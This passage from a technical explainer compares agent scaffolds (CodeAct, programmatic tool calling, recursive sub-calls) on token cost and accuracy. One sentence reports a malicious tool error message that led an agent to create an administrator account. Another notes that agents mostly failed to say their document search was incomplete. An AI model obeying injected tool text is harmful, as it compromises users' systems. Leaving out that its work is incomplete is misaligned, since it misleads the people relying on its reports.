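Python is well suited to exact operations on structured data. If the company with the 40 customer letters had recorded a promised and an actual delivery date for every order, a short program could compare the dates and count the late deliveries. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) gave 15 models JSON data from tools and had them either answer directly or write code to find the answer. On questions that needed filtering or adding up, every model was more accurate with code. On questions that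 only required picking out a value, 10 of the 15 did better answering directly.

The letters have no such structure, and Python has no function for deciding whether a customer is complaining about a late delivery. The cheapest thing a CodeAct agent can do is guess at the wording:

```
late = [n for n, text in letters.items() if "late" in text.lower()]
print(len(late), late)
```

The first model call reads the 2,000-token base prompt. If the program takes 100 tokens and its output takes 200, the second call reads 2,300, for a total of 4,300. The ReAct agent that read one letter at a time used 902,000.

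The number is also wrong because the program counts every letter that mentions chocolate, which contains "late". Searching for whole words would fix that, but the program would still misclassify the letters about the late payment and the late cake. The model can add more phrases to the list, but it has to think of them without having read the letters.

Keyword search can work well. In *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), it led to more accurate answers about old conversations than a search based on similarity of meaning, perhaps because the answers often appeared word for word in the text. *GrepSeek* (2026), however, describes an agent that missed the right document because it did not guess how a name was spelled.

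Frontier agents make the same mistake on a larger scale. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document that met a condition in collections of thousands or hundreds of thousands of documents. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both running in Codex, typically looked at a sample, wrote filtering rules and refined them after checking some of the matches. They found 63% and 70% of the target documents, respectively. One rule checked whether the words of a claim also appeared in the evidence. It missed a false claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings, because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

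When the agents received only 100 documents, half of them targets, they scored 93% to 94% on F1, which combines the share of targets found with the share of answers that are correct. Judging the documents was therefore not the main difficulty. In the large collections, most documents never entered the context, yet in 184 of 200 runs the agent did not say in its final message that the search was incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5, which usually had sub-agents read the documents, found 82% of the targets at about nine times the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol.

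With only 40 letters, the agent can print them all with a two-line loop. The second model call then reads 2,000 tokens of base prompt, 100 of code and 36,000 of letters. Across both calls, the total is 40,100 input tokens, about the same as requesting all 40 letters in parallel, and the model has to process the same long input. On the synthetic part of OOLONG, Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 86% with 8,000 tokens of input and 76% with 32,000, which is close to the length of the letters. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 91% to 82%.

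As a compromise, the agent can use an interpreter session to print ten letters at a time. It begins each new program by adding the numbers of the late deliveries it has just read about to a stored list. This takes six model calls and about 139,500 input tokens. The model judges each letter soon after reading it, and Python counts the list at the end, so the model can still misjudge a letter but can't miscount. All 36,000 tokens of letters still enter one context, because in plain CodeAct the model can read a letter only by printing it there.

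## Do code actions still beat structured tool calls with current models?

With current models, code actions usually save tokens on tasks that need many tool calls. Their effect on the success rate depends on the task, how well the tools are documented and whether the agent could already run code.

In the 2024 CodeAct experiments, GPT-4's success rate on multi-tool tasks was about 20 percentage points higher with code than with one JSON call per turn. Since then, developers have trained models to make structured calls, often several in parallel, and have built code actions into the same tool-calling interfaces.

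### How programmatic tool calling works

Developers call the current form of code action programmatic tool calling, or "code mode", Cloudflare's name for it. As in CodeAct, the model writes a script that calls tools as functions, now with typed arguments, and sees only what the script prints. The scaffold runs the script in a sandbox. The tools often come from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's 2024 open standard for connecting agents to outside systems.

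The method differs from CodeAct mainly in that not every action has to be code. The agent runs a script through a structured tool call that takes the program as its argument, and the developer can also let it call other tools directly.

The worked example in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* is a request to find the employees who went over their travel budget. The team has 20 people, each with 50 to 100 expense items. With direct calls, every item enters the context and the model has to do the sums. With programmatic calling, it can write something like this:

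```
over = []
for p in get_team_members("engineering"):
    spent = sum(e["amount"] for e in get_expenses(p["id"], "Q3"))
    if spent > get_budget_by_level(p["level"])["travel_limit"]:
        over.append((p["name"], spent))
print(over)
```

According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* documentation, the company's server pauses the script whenever it calls a tool and sends a request to the developer's application. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the script, which then continues. When the script finishes, the model receives two or three names.

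The model writes this script before it has seen any expenses, so it needs the name of each item's `amount` field in advance and can't change its plan halfway through if the data look odd. With direct calls, it would read each result before choosing its next step.

Generated code also needs a secure sandbox and gives attackers new ways to attack. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool whose error message led an agent to create an administrator account while rewriting its script.

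### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic sells this feature, and the figures below are its own.

| Test | Tokens or cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens | not given |
| BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA (web research) | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
| Project-management agent with 75 tools | 38% fewer billed input tokens | no change |
| τ²-bench (simulated customer service) | 8% higher cost | no change |

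The web research result comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which used code to discard irrelevant parts of web pages before reading them, according to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*. The comparison runs had no other tools, so they show the benefit of adding code to an agent that had none.

In τ²-bench, the agent makes only one or two tool calls per turn, one after the other. Combining so few calls in a script saves less work than writing and running the script adds.

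Anthropic gives an illustrative example with a much larger saving, in which an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a sales database using 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000, a 98.7% reduction. The saving relies on the agent loading only the tool definitions it needs, which a scaffold can also do without code actions. Anthropic's separate tool search feature works with ordinary structured calls, and in another of its examples it cuts the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

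### Writing the call: 14 models on BFCL

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, by Patel, Sen and colleagues, is the broadest independent comparison, and it tests whether models write tool calls correctly. Fourteen OpenAI and Anthropic models each attempted 309 tasks from the fourth version of BFCL, once with JSON calls and once with programmatic calling. A task counted as correct only if the model wrote every required call with the right arguments. The table shows results for half of the models.

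| Model | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |

Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, and those 11 gained 4.3 points on average. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, so code's average over all 14 models was slightly below JSON's (77.0% vs. 78.6%).

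All three failed because they wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, which caused a Python syntax error. Each error scored zero because the test allowed one script and no second attempt. In an ordinary agent loop, the model would see the error and could correct it, so the mistake probably does less harm in practice than it did in this test.

Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code follows model generation, but the release dates don't quite fit. GPT-5.4-mini had trouble with line breaks, while GPT-5-nano, a small model released seven months earlier, did not.

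The largest gains may also overstate the benefit of code. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, released in 2026, each gained 10.6 points, but they started from JSON scores of 72.2% and 73.5%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 81.9% with JSON. It seems unlikely that the newer models are worse at filling in a function's arguments, so the prompt, the JSON interface or the strict matching of answers may have held them back. With code, they score only one to two points higher than GPT-4o did with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best score in both formats, and its two scores differ by only 1.3 points.

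In BFCL's parallel categories, where a task needs several independent calls, code scored 14.1 points lower than structured calls on average (71.4% to 85.5%), although tasks with several calls are where code should help most. The newline error accounts for part of this gap, because scripts with several calls tend to have several lines. Code did best on a large category of requests from real users, where it beat structured calls by ten points.

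#### Chains, many calls and many tools

Patel and colleagues added three smaller tests. One had chains of 2 to 20 calls, in which each call depends on the one before. Another asked for 7 to 48 independent calls at once. In the last, they compared a prompt that described only the relevant tools with one that described 128. Averaged over the 14 models, the results are:

| Test | Tasks | JSON | Code |
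|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| Many independent calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Relevant tools only | 31 | 83.6% | 72.6% |
| 128 tools | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% |

On chains of tool calls, code did better for six models, worse for seven and the same for one. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 40.4% with code because of the newline error, and without that error code would be slightly ahead. Patel and colleagues report an 18.8-point advantage for code on chains of 12 or more calls, but only about ten tasks were that long. Thirteen models finished faster with code because one script replaced several model calls, but GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long because it reasoned at length before writing the script.

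A more basic problem with the chains is that BFCL's functions here are stubs that return their own arguments. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. The circumference function returns `{"radius": 7}`, so the script has to calculate 2π × 7 itself and pass the number to the next function. Code actions are mainly supposed to make it easier to pass results between tools, but these chains never pass a real result.

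Code had its clearest advantage in the test with many independent calls, but only at the extremes. Ten of the 14 models scored 100% in both formats. GPT-5 scored 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with code, because it began to leave out JSON calls when it needed more than 13. In extra trials, Claude Sonnet 5 made every JSON call when it needed 70, but never completed a trial that needed 100. With a script, it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol also made 100 calls in JSON, so the limit depends on the model rather than the format. Code used fewer tokens than JSON above about 26 calls and more below that.

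When the number of tools rose to 128, JSON lost 2.3 points and code gained 5.5. Patel and colleagues present this as evidence that code works well with crowded prompts. But over 90% of code's gain comes from the three models with the newline error, which had done very badly with the short prompt, and JSON was still ahead with 128 tools. For the other 11 models, the extra tools made almost no difference to code's score.

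Together, these tests show that most recent models can write a tool call about as well in Python as in JSON, but they can't show whether a script helps once the tools return data the agent needs.

### Using the results: Rai's pre-registered test

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested this with tools that do return data. Rai built a simulated company with 42 tools for billing, logs, calendars, customer records and similar jobs. A program checked whether the agent had left the company in the right state, so an agent could not pass by just describing the right actions. Rai fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then ran 119 tasks kept sealed during the system's development.

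In the plain condition, the prompt described all 42 tools and the agent used JSON calls. In the code condition, the agent searched for the tools it needed and could run up to three scripts per task. The three open models ran without built-in reasoning. The last column of the table shows results from another experiment, in which Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns.

| Model | Plain calls | Code | Tokens per task, plain | Tokens per task, code | Code without return descriptions |
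|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 | 16.0% |

Code actions raised the success rate by 13 points for Qwen and 19 for Nemotron. Gemma's gain of 2.5 points is too small to distinguish from chance. Token use fell by 70% to 90%.

The 119 tasks come from only 21 templates, so they are not fully independent. Rai therefore repeated the analysis by resampling whole templates. Code still had an advantage for Qwen and Nemotron on the measure he had registered, a score that starts from success and subtracts small penalties for tokens and time. But much of the advantage for Nemotron comes from the token penalty, because its plain runs were so long.

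The two conditions differ in more than the action format, since only the code agent searched for its tools. Rai also ran a version in which a small model chose the relevant tools beforehand, usually two or three, and the agent then used either JSON or code. This is a closer comparison of the formats:

| Model | Chosen tools, JSON | Chosen tools, code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.4% | 98.3% |
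| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 93.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.3% | 67.2% |

Code outperformed structured tool calls with all three models and used 60% to 70% fewer tokens. When whole templates are resampled, only code's advantage with Qwen on the registered score remains statistically clear. The code agents could also fall back on JSON, and Nemotron did so in 13.4% of its runs. Even so, the result suggests that the token savings come mostly from the scripts and not just from shorter tool lists.

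The benefit grows with the number of tools. In a small trial of ten tasks with Qwen, plain tool calling used 16,000 tokens per task with 42 tools and 148,000 with 200. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fitted in the context window and every task failed. The code agent, which looked up descriptions as it needed them, used 12,000 tokens per task with 2,000 tools and completed nine of the ten tasks. Most of its advantage here came from tool search.

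### Why scripts need to know what tools return

Removing the return descriptions had a larger effect than switching from JSON to code. Nemotron's success rate with code fell from 55.5% to 16.0%, less than half its rate with plain calls. Gemma's rate also fell well below its own plain-call rate, while Qwen's hardly changed.

In the budget example, a bare function description would look like this:

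```
get_expenses(user_id: str, quarter: str) -> list
```

The model learns that it will get a list but not what the list contains, so it has to guess whether an item's cost is under `amount`, `total` or `price`. If it writes `e["total"]` and the field does not exist, Python raises an error and the model can try again. If it writes the more cautious `e.get("total", 0)`, a wrong guess raises no error, and the script reports zero spending. An agent using direct calls avoids this problem because it reads the expenses before using them.

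A model can guard against errors by printing one result before writing the main script. In Rai's set-up, this uses up one of the three scripts allowed, and it may be how Qwen worked without the descriptions.

LeVine and colleagues, whose models often made silent errors of this kind, also had a model check each script against the tool documentation before running it. This raised the average success rate on multi-tool tasks to 86%, 12 points higher than when the models ran and revised their scripts. The checks helped most on tasks such as trip planning, where values pass between tools, and did not help on single calls. They still helped when LeVine and colleagues shortened the tool descriptions, but did more harm than good when the documentation gave the wrong parameter names.

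Anthropic likewise advises developers to document return formats, because Claude has to write code that reads them. Many existing tools were written for direct calls, which didn't need such descriptions. Moving these tools to code mode unchanged could make an agent worse, and a study that used them to compare code with direct calls would partly measure the documentation. In Rai's first runs, before he added the descriptions, Nemotron solved 18.5% of the development tasks with code and 41.2% with plain calls. With the descriptions, it solved 50.4% with code.

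Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and adjusted them on his development tasks, so they may be better than those a typical tool provides. MCP servers can declare the format of their output, but he didn't test whether these declarations would be enough. He also didn't use real servers, where tools take time to respond and sometimes fail.

### Agents that can already run code

The plain agents in Rai's study could not run programs. Most coding agents can, through the shell, and the question is whether they work better without their other tools. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested this in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5.

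Each agent worked in three set-ups: its default tools, a shell with some file-reading tools, and a single tool that ran Python and shell commands in a persistent session. The tasks were 93 computing problems that Yang and colleagues wrote and 100 problems from SWE-bench. Each agent attempted every task three times in each set-up. The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two set-ups.

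| Agent and tasks | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computing | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Codex, computing | +2.5 points | −6.7% (within noise) |
| Claude Code, SWE-bench | −1.7 points | +14.4% (within noise) |
| Codex, SWE-bench | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate is statistically significant. The agents could write and run a program in every setup, so taking away the other tools changed how they worked but had little effect on what they could solve. This fits with Rai's larger gains, which came from giving scripts to agents that had none.

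The costs depend on details of the two agents. On SWE-bench, Codex made about 18 model calls per run with or without the restriction, but in the restricted runs it put several file searches into one script and printed less of what it found. On one problem, a broad keyword search with the default tools returned about 40,000 characters, the most Codex allows, while a narrower search in the restricted run returned about 1,500.

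Without its usual text-replacement tool, Claude Code had to write a small Python script for every file edit. Its output tokens rose by 40%, and by more on problems that needed longer edits. However, on problems it solved in all three set-ups, the total cost was 4% higher, which is within noise. Most of the extra cost came from long runs that failed.

One weakness of the experiment is that Codex has no setting for turning off its file-editing tool. Yang and colleagues could only instruct Codex not to use the tool, although the logs show that Codex rarely used it.

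### Which tasks suit a script

The benefit of giving a code tool to agents that lack one also varies. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same practice tasks, one to make tool calls step by step and the other to combine them in blocks of code. When tested on tasks with real MCP servers, the copy that wrote code solved 33.3% and the other solved 20.9%.

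Nearly all of the difference came from two of the four kinds of task. On financial analysis, code actions raised the success rate from 32.5% to 62.5% and cut average token use from 916,000 to 199,000. On managing code repositories, they raised the success rate from 7.1% to 25.0%. On web search, code actions succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 16% for structured tool calls, but used 60% more tokens, which Du and colleagues attribute to deeper searching.

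Answering a financial question often means looking up the same figures for several companies and then doing a calculation. The model can plan all of this before it sees any data. In a web search, the model usually has to read one page before it can choose the next query.

Felendler and colleagues found a similar split with three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Code reduced tokens, time and turns overall, and other models acting as judges usually rated the results about equally. On some tasks that spanned three servers, the agent with code did worse, typically because its script left out a condition that an agent working step by step could have noticed. There were only four three-server tasks, so this finding is tentative. Step-by-step calls also sometimes did better when the agent had to gather and summarise text from Wikipedia or Reddit.

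The number of calls in a chain therefore matters less than whether a program can link them. Finding the cheapest flight and adding its price to a hotel bill takes several dependent steps, but a program can pass each result to the next step. In a customer service conversation, the next step may depend on what the customer meant, so the model has to look at each result. Anthropic lists such conversations among the poor uses of programmatic calling, along with tasks that need only a few calls with short answers.

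By this standard, a script suits only part of the work on the 40 customer letters. It can fetch the letters and add up the verdicts, but it cannot judge a letter unless it can call a model.

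## How does a model hand sub-tasks to further calls of itself?

Recursive scaffolds let a running model start further model calls, for example to judge each of the 40 customer letters. Each new call, or child, has a fresh context and returns only its result to the call that started it, its parent. Children may be able to start their own children. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls this structure an execution tree, with the original task at its root.

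### From ADaPT to ReCode

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller et al., 2023) splits a task only after the model has failed at it. A ReAct loop first attempts the whole task and ends by reporting success or failure. After a failure, the program calls the model with a separate planning prompt to get three to five steps, then applies the same procedure to each step, down to a maximum depth. For example, if the agent fails to put a clean mug on a desk, the planner might split the task into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the agent then fails to find a mug, the planner might split that step into looking on the countertop or, failing that, in the cabinet. The planner joins steps with AND if all must succeed and with OR if one success is enough.

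Easy tasks therefore need no plan, and the model can write a short plan without guessing where the mug is. However, it must fail at a task at least once before splitting it. The method also depends on the model's own report of success, which Prasad and colleagues found reliable in their text games but list as a limitation.

In ADaPT, a fixed program decides when to split. Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *THREAD*, leave that decision to the model while it is writing. Let Y be the text that a call has written so far. When Y ends with a marker that requests a child, the scaffold pauses the parent, runs the child and appends its result:

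```
Y ← Y + ψ(THREAD(φ(Y)))
```

The function φ selects what the child call receives, and ψ selects what it returns to the parent. In the experiments, φ passed on only the last line of the parent's text, with the values of any variables filled in, and ψ returned only what the child printed at the end. The parent gets this result before it generates its next step, so it can change its plan if the child found nothing.

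THREAD needs worked examples to show the model how to delegate. *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) doesn't need them because it makes delegation an ordinary structured tool call, with written instructions as its argument. Depending on the version of the tool, the parent either waits for the child's reply or continues working and collects it later. The second version risks the parent never collecting the reply.

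Two other designs start a child when a program calls a function that doesn't exist. The first is REPL-Plan, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models*. For example, a shopping agent can write a loop that opens each product page and calls the undefined function `item_matches(item, description)`. The scaffold catches the error and opens a child interpreter session, where the model reads the arguments, judges the product and returns a value. The child shares no variables with its parent. If the loop calls `item_matches` again, the same session resumes with its history. This helps the model judge products consistently, but the child's context grows with each call instead of starting fresh.

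*RECODE* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole plan as functions of this kind. A run starts from a single placeholder, `solve(instruction, observation)`. The model replaces it with a few lines that can mix primitive actions, such as `run('open refrigerator')`, with further placeholders, such as `cook_meal()`. The scaffold executes the lines in order and calls the model again at each placeholder, until only primitive actions remain. If the code fails, the model tries again with the error message. All levels share one set of variables. The model receives them but no history, so it loses anything it did not store there.

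| Design | What starts a child | What the child sees | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADaPT | A failed attempt | The sub-task | Success or failure |
| THREAD | A marker in the parent's text | The parent's last line | Printed text |
| ReDel | A structured tool call | Written instructions | The child's reply |
| REPL-Plan | A call to an undefined function | Arguments and earlier calls to that function | A value |
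| ReCode | A call to an undefined function | The function call and shared variables | Changes to the variables |

### The recursive language model, step by step

REPL-Plan already allowed a program to delegate inside a loop, but the scaffold still printed every observation into the model's context. The recursive language model of Zhang and colleagues keeps the user's input out of that context as well. It works as follows:

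1. The scaffold opens an interpreter session and stores the user's entire prompt in a variable called `context`. It also adds a function, `llm_query`, that sends a string to a model and returns the reply.
2. The root model receives its instructions and a few facts about the variable, such as its length and a short prefix.
3. The root writes code that can search the variable, cut it into pieces and call `llm_query` on them, including inside a loop.
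4. The scaffold runs the code and adds it to the root's context, along with a shortened version of whatever it printed.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the root either writes an answer or names a variable that contains one.

In one run that Zhang and colleagues report, GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a food festival. The 1,000 input documents held 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what GPT-5 can read at once. The root call first searched for the names of dishes and places that fitted the clues. It then passed an excerpt from one promising document to a sub-call, which returned a name. The root confirmed the name with two more sub-calls and answered correctly. The whole run cost about eight cents, and most of the text never reached any model.

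The root's context still fills up, though slowly. If its window holds K tokens and each turn adds c tokens, the root has at most K/c turns. GPT-5's 272,000-token window allows 272 turns at 1,000 tokens each, but each turn can launch any number of sub-calls.

#### Three differences from a similar scaffold

Zhang and colleagues contrast their design with a similar-looking scaffold, which also has code execution and a tool for calling a model but differs in three ways.

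The scaffold places the user's prompt directly in the context, so the input has to fit in the window. Once the window fills, the scaffold has to compact the text and may lose details.

The model also has to write the final answer itself, which limits the answer's length. One test task is to list every pair of users who have asked certain kinds of question. In one run 131 users qualified, which makes 8,515 pairs. A recursive language model can build that list with two nested loops and return the variable.

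Finally, code execution and sub-calls are separate actions, so a program cannot call the model, and the model has to write out every delegation itself. If the 40 letters were in its context, it would have to copy each one into a request, which would take 36,000 output tokens. This is less of a problem if the children can open files, because the parent can then write "read letter 7 and decide whether it complains of late delivery". At 100 tokens each, 40 such requests take 4,000 output tokens. For 40,000 letters they would take 4 million, while a loop that called the model would still take about 100.

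### Sub-calls, recursive calls and full sub-agents

`llm_query` makes a plain sub-call, in which the child model has no tools and replies once. When Zhang and colleagues allow a recursion depth above 1, they add a second function, `rlm_query`, which gives the child its own interpreter session and lets it delegate further. At the maximum depth, `rlm_query` falls back to a plain call. The sub-calls can go to a different model, as in the GPT-5 experiments, which used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for them.

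In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026), each child is a full sub-agent that plans before it acts and can read, write and search files, run shell commands and search the web. For one to five sub-tasks, the parent uses structured tool calls. For more than five, it writes a script that starts the sub-agents in parallel, because model providers limit how many structured calls fit in one turn. The sub-agents can't see the parent's context or one another's. They write their results to a shared file, and the parent receives only what the script prints.

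By default, delegation can go three levels deep. It is unclear how much the deeper levels contribute, because Lumer and colleagues did not vary the depth, and the sub-agent prompts they print mention files and shell commands but not spawning. They describe recursive language models as recursion over model calls without tools. That is true of the sub-calls at depth 1, but the root always has an interpreter, and at greater depths its children can have one too.

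A plain sub-call is enough to decide whether a letter complains of late delivery. Checking the complaint against the courier's records would need a sub-agent with access to those records.

Gandhi and colleagues, who mainly study how to train models to delegate, use a design between these two. Their `launch_subagent` function starts a child with its own interpreter. The child can return any Python object, such as a list of dates, so the parent's program doesn't have to extract the dates from a paragraph. The parent can also run independent children in parallel, whereas Zhang and colleagues' implementation runs sub-calls one after another, which makes some runs very slow.

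### The letters, delegated

With the 40 letters stored as a list in `context`, the root can write:

```
question = "Does this customer complain of late delivery? Answer yes or no.\n"
late = []
for n, text in enumerate(context, start=1):
    if llm_query(question + text).strip().lower().startswith("yes"):
        late.append(n)
print(len(late), late)
```

Each sub-call reads one 900-token letter and about 100 tokens of instructions, so the 40 sub-calls read 40,000 tokens. The root reads its 2,000-token base prompt in the first call. In the second, it reads that prompt again, plus 100 tokens of code and 200 of output, for 2,300 tokens. The total is 44,300 input tokens. A real run would probably take another turn or two, since models usually start by printing a few lines to check the format.

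The program could also send ten letters at a time, or start a full sub-agent for each letter. If a sub-agent has a base prompt of 2,000 tokens and makes two calls, one to request its letter and one to judge it, it reads 2,000 tokens in the first call and 3,000 in the second.

| Method | Total input tokens | Longest single input |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one letter per turn | 902,000 | 42,000 |
| CodeAct, all letters printed at once | 40,100 | 38,100 |
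| One sub-call per letter | 44,300 | 2,300 |
| One sub-call per ten letters | 40,700 | 9,100 |
| One sub-agent per letter | 204,300 | 3,000 |

Sub-calls use slightly more tokens than printing every letter, but no call has to find and combine evidence across a long input. Each call judges a single letter, and Python does the counting. Full sub-agents have the same benefit but cost almost five times as much, because each one reads its own instructions and tool descriptions twice. Prompt caching would remove much of this extra cost, since those instructions are the same for every sub-agent.

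The count can still be wrong with delegation. If each judgment is correct 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. If each is correct 99% of the time, the chance is about 67%. Some wrong judgments would cancel out in the total, but the list of letters would still be wrong.

### How delegation fails

#### A bad split

A parent often has to divide the task before it has read much of the input. If the program asks each sub-call whether the customer mentions something being late, every sub-call could answer correctly and the total would still include the apology for a late payment. A program that cuts the text into equal blocks of characters will split some customers' letters across two blocks.

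Zhang and colleagues tested how much the first split matters by changing the worked examples in GPT-5's prompt on OOLONG. The model often recovered from a poor first split, but the split still affected its overall performance. Adding worked examples led to better splits and better scores, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

A model can also delegate too little, which Zhu and colleagues call overcommitment, or too much, which they call undercommitment. An overcommitted agent takes on a task that is too large and fills its context with search results. The original request may then drop out of the context, and the agent summarises whatever is left. An undercommitted agent wrongly decides that it lacks the necessary tools and passes the whole task to a child, which may do the same. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each pattern occurred.

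| Tasks | GPT-4o, too little | GPT-4o, too much | GPT-3.5, too little | GPT-3.5, too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across many Wikipedia pages | 22.7 | 11.3 | 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Travel planning | 41.1 | 0.5 | 96.7 | 0 |
| Tasks on websites | 31.3 | 44.8 | 54.6 | 17.7 |

These are rough estimates based on the shape of the execution tree. Zhu and colleagues counted every run with at most two agents as overcommitted, so the figures include runs where the task needed only one child. The models are also old. Still, the stronger model delegated more in all three settings, and on websites it passed tasks on unchanged in almost half its runs.

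Newer systems also sometimes fail to delegate. Lumer and colleagues report that their GPT-5 parent agent sometimes answered directly without starting sub-agents, mostly on longer inputs, where delegation should help most. How often this happened is unclear, because they also write that every run produced a spawning script.

#### Information lost between parent and child

A child call can't use context that its parent didn't pass on. If a customer writes only that "the same thing has happened again", a sub-call given only this letter can't identify what happened the first time. A single long context would at least contain the earlier letter. THREAD's children lack information they need whenever the last line of the parent's text omits it, and ReCode's children lack it when an earlier step did not save its result.

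A model can also fail to return the results it has assembled from its sub-calls. In the run with 8,515 pairs, Qwen3-Coder had sub-calls classify 787 questions, built the list of pairs and stored it in a variable, but its attempt to return the variable failed. It then repeated the classification several times with new sub-calls and finally wrote out its own answer, which was wrong. Zhang and colleagues think this happened partly because nobody had trained the model for this scaffold or tuned the prompt to it.

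#### Errors at every level

Each additional level of recursion gives the model another chance to make the same kind of mistake. With plain sub-calls, only the root writes code, but at greater depths the children do too. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5 when writing code for the recursive scaffold, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its worse average results at greater depths to these repeated errors.

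In ADaPT, the dangerous error is a false report of success. If the agent wrongly reports that it has found a mug, the program never splits that step and moves on to the cleaning. If OR joins the search steps, the program also skips the remaining places to look.

Even without such errors, splitting a task too finely can hurt performance. When Yu and colleagues varied ReCode's maximum depth on simulated science experiments, performance rose up to a depth of 8 and then declined, probably because the model had broken the task into fragments that were too small. They tested this with only one model, GPT-4o mini, and one set of tasks.

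#### Runaway cost

A loop lets a model start ten thousand sub-calls with as little code as ten. Given 3,182 short questions to classify, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that made a sub-call for each one. On tasks like this it made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls, while GPT-5 made around ten. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt, telling it to put about 200,000 characters into each call. The warning limits the cost but works against the purpose of delegation, which is to avoid long inputs. At four characters per token, the 40 letters come to about 144,000 characters, so a model that followed the advice would send them all to one sub-call.

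The median run of the recursive scaffold with GPT-5 cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but the mean cost was higher because a few runs were very long.

A depth limit is a weak safeguard. If every agent starts b children and the limit is D, the tree can contain

```
1 + b + b² + … + b^D
```

agents. With 40 children each, that is 41 agents at depth 1 and 65,641 at depth 3. Gandhi and colleagues also limit the number of steps each agent can take, but a single step can contain a loop that launches thousands of children. To cap the cost of a run, the scaffold has to count calls or tokens across the whole tree and stop when they reach a fixed budget.

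## On which tasks do recursive sub-agents beat a single loop?

Recursive sub-agents beat a single loop most clearly when a long input contains many items and the model has to judge each one. When the answer depends on only a few passages, a single loop that can search the input with code does about as well. On short inputs, delegation has lowered scores in some tests. The evidence is mixed for tasks whose steps depend on one another.

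Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, testing GPT-5 on four benchmarks with long inputs. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about a code repository. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 hard search questions, each with 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG has 50 tasks of 131,000 tokens, in which the model sorts thousands of trivia questions into six categories and compares the totals. OOLONG-Pairs has 20 tasks of 32,000 tokens, in which the model lists every pair of users who asked certain kinds of questions.

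| Scaffold | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-5 alone) | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
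| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The zero scores on BrowseComp-Plus come from inputs that did not fit in the context window. Plain CodeAct avoided this with a search tool, but on the other benchmarks both CodeAct scaffolds put the whole input into the context. The recursive model at depth 0, which keeps the input in a variable but cannot make sub-calls, is a fairer example of a single loop.

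### Finding a few passages

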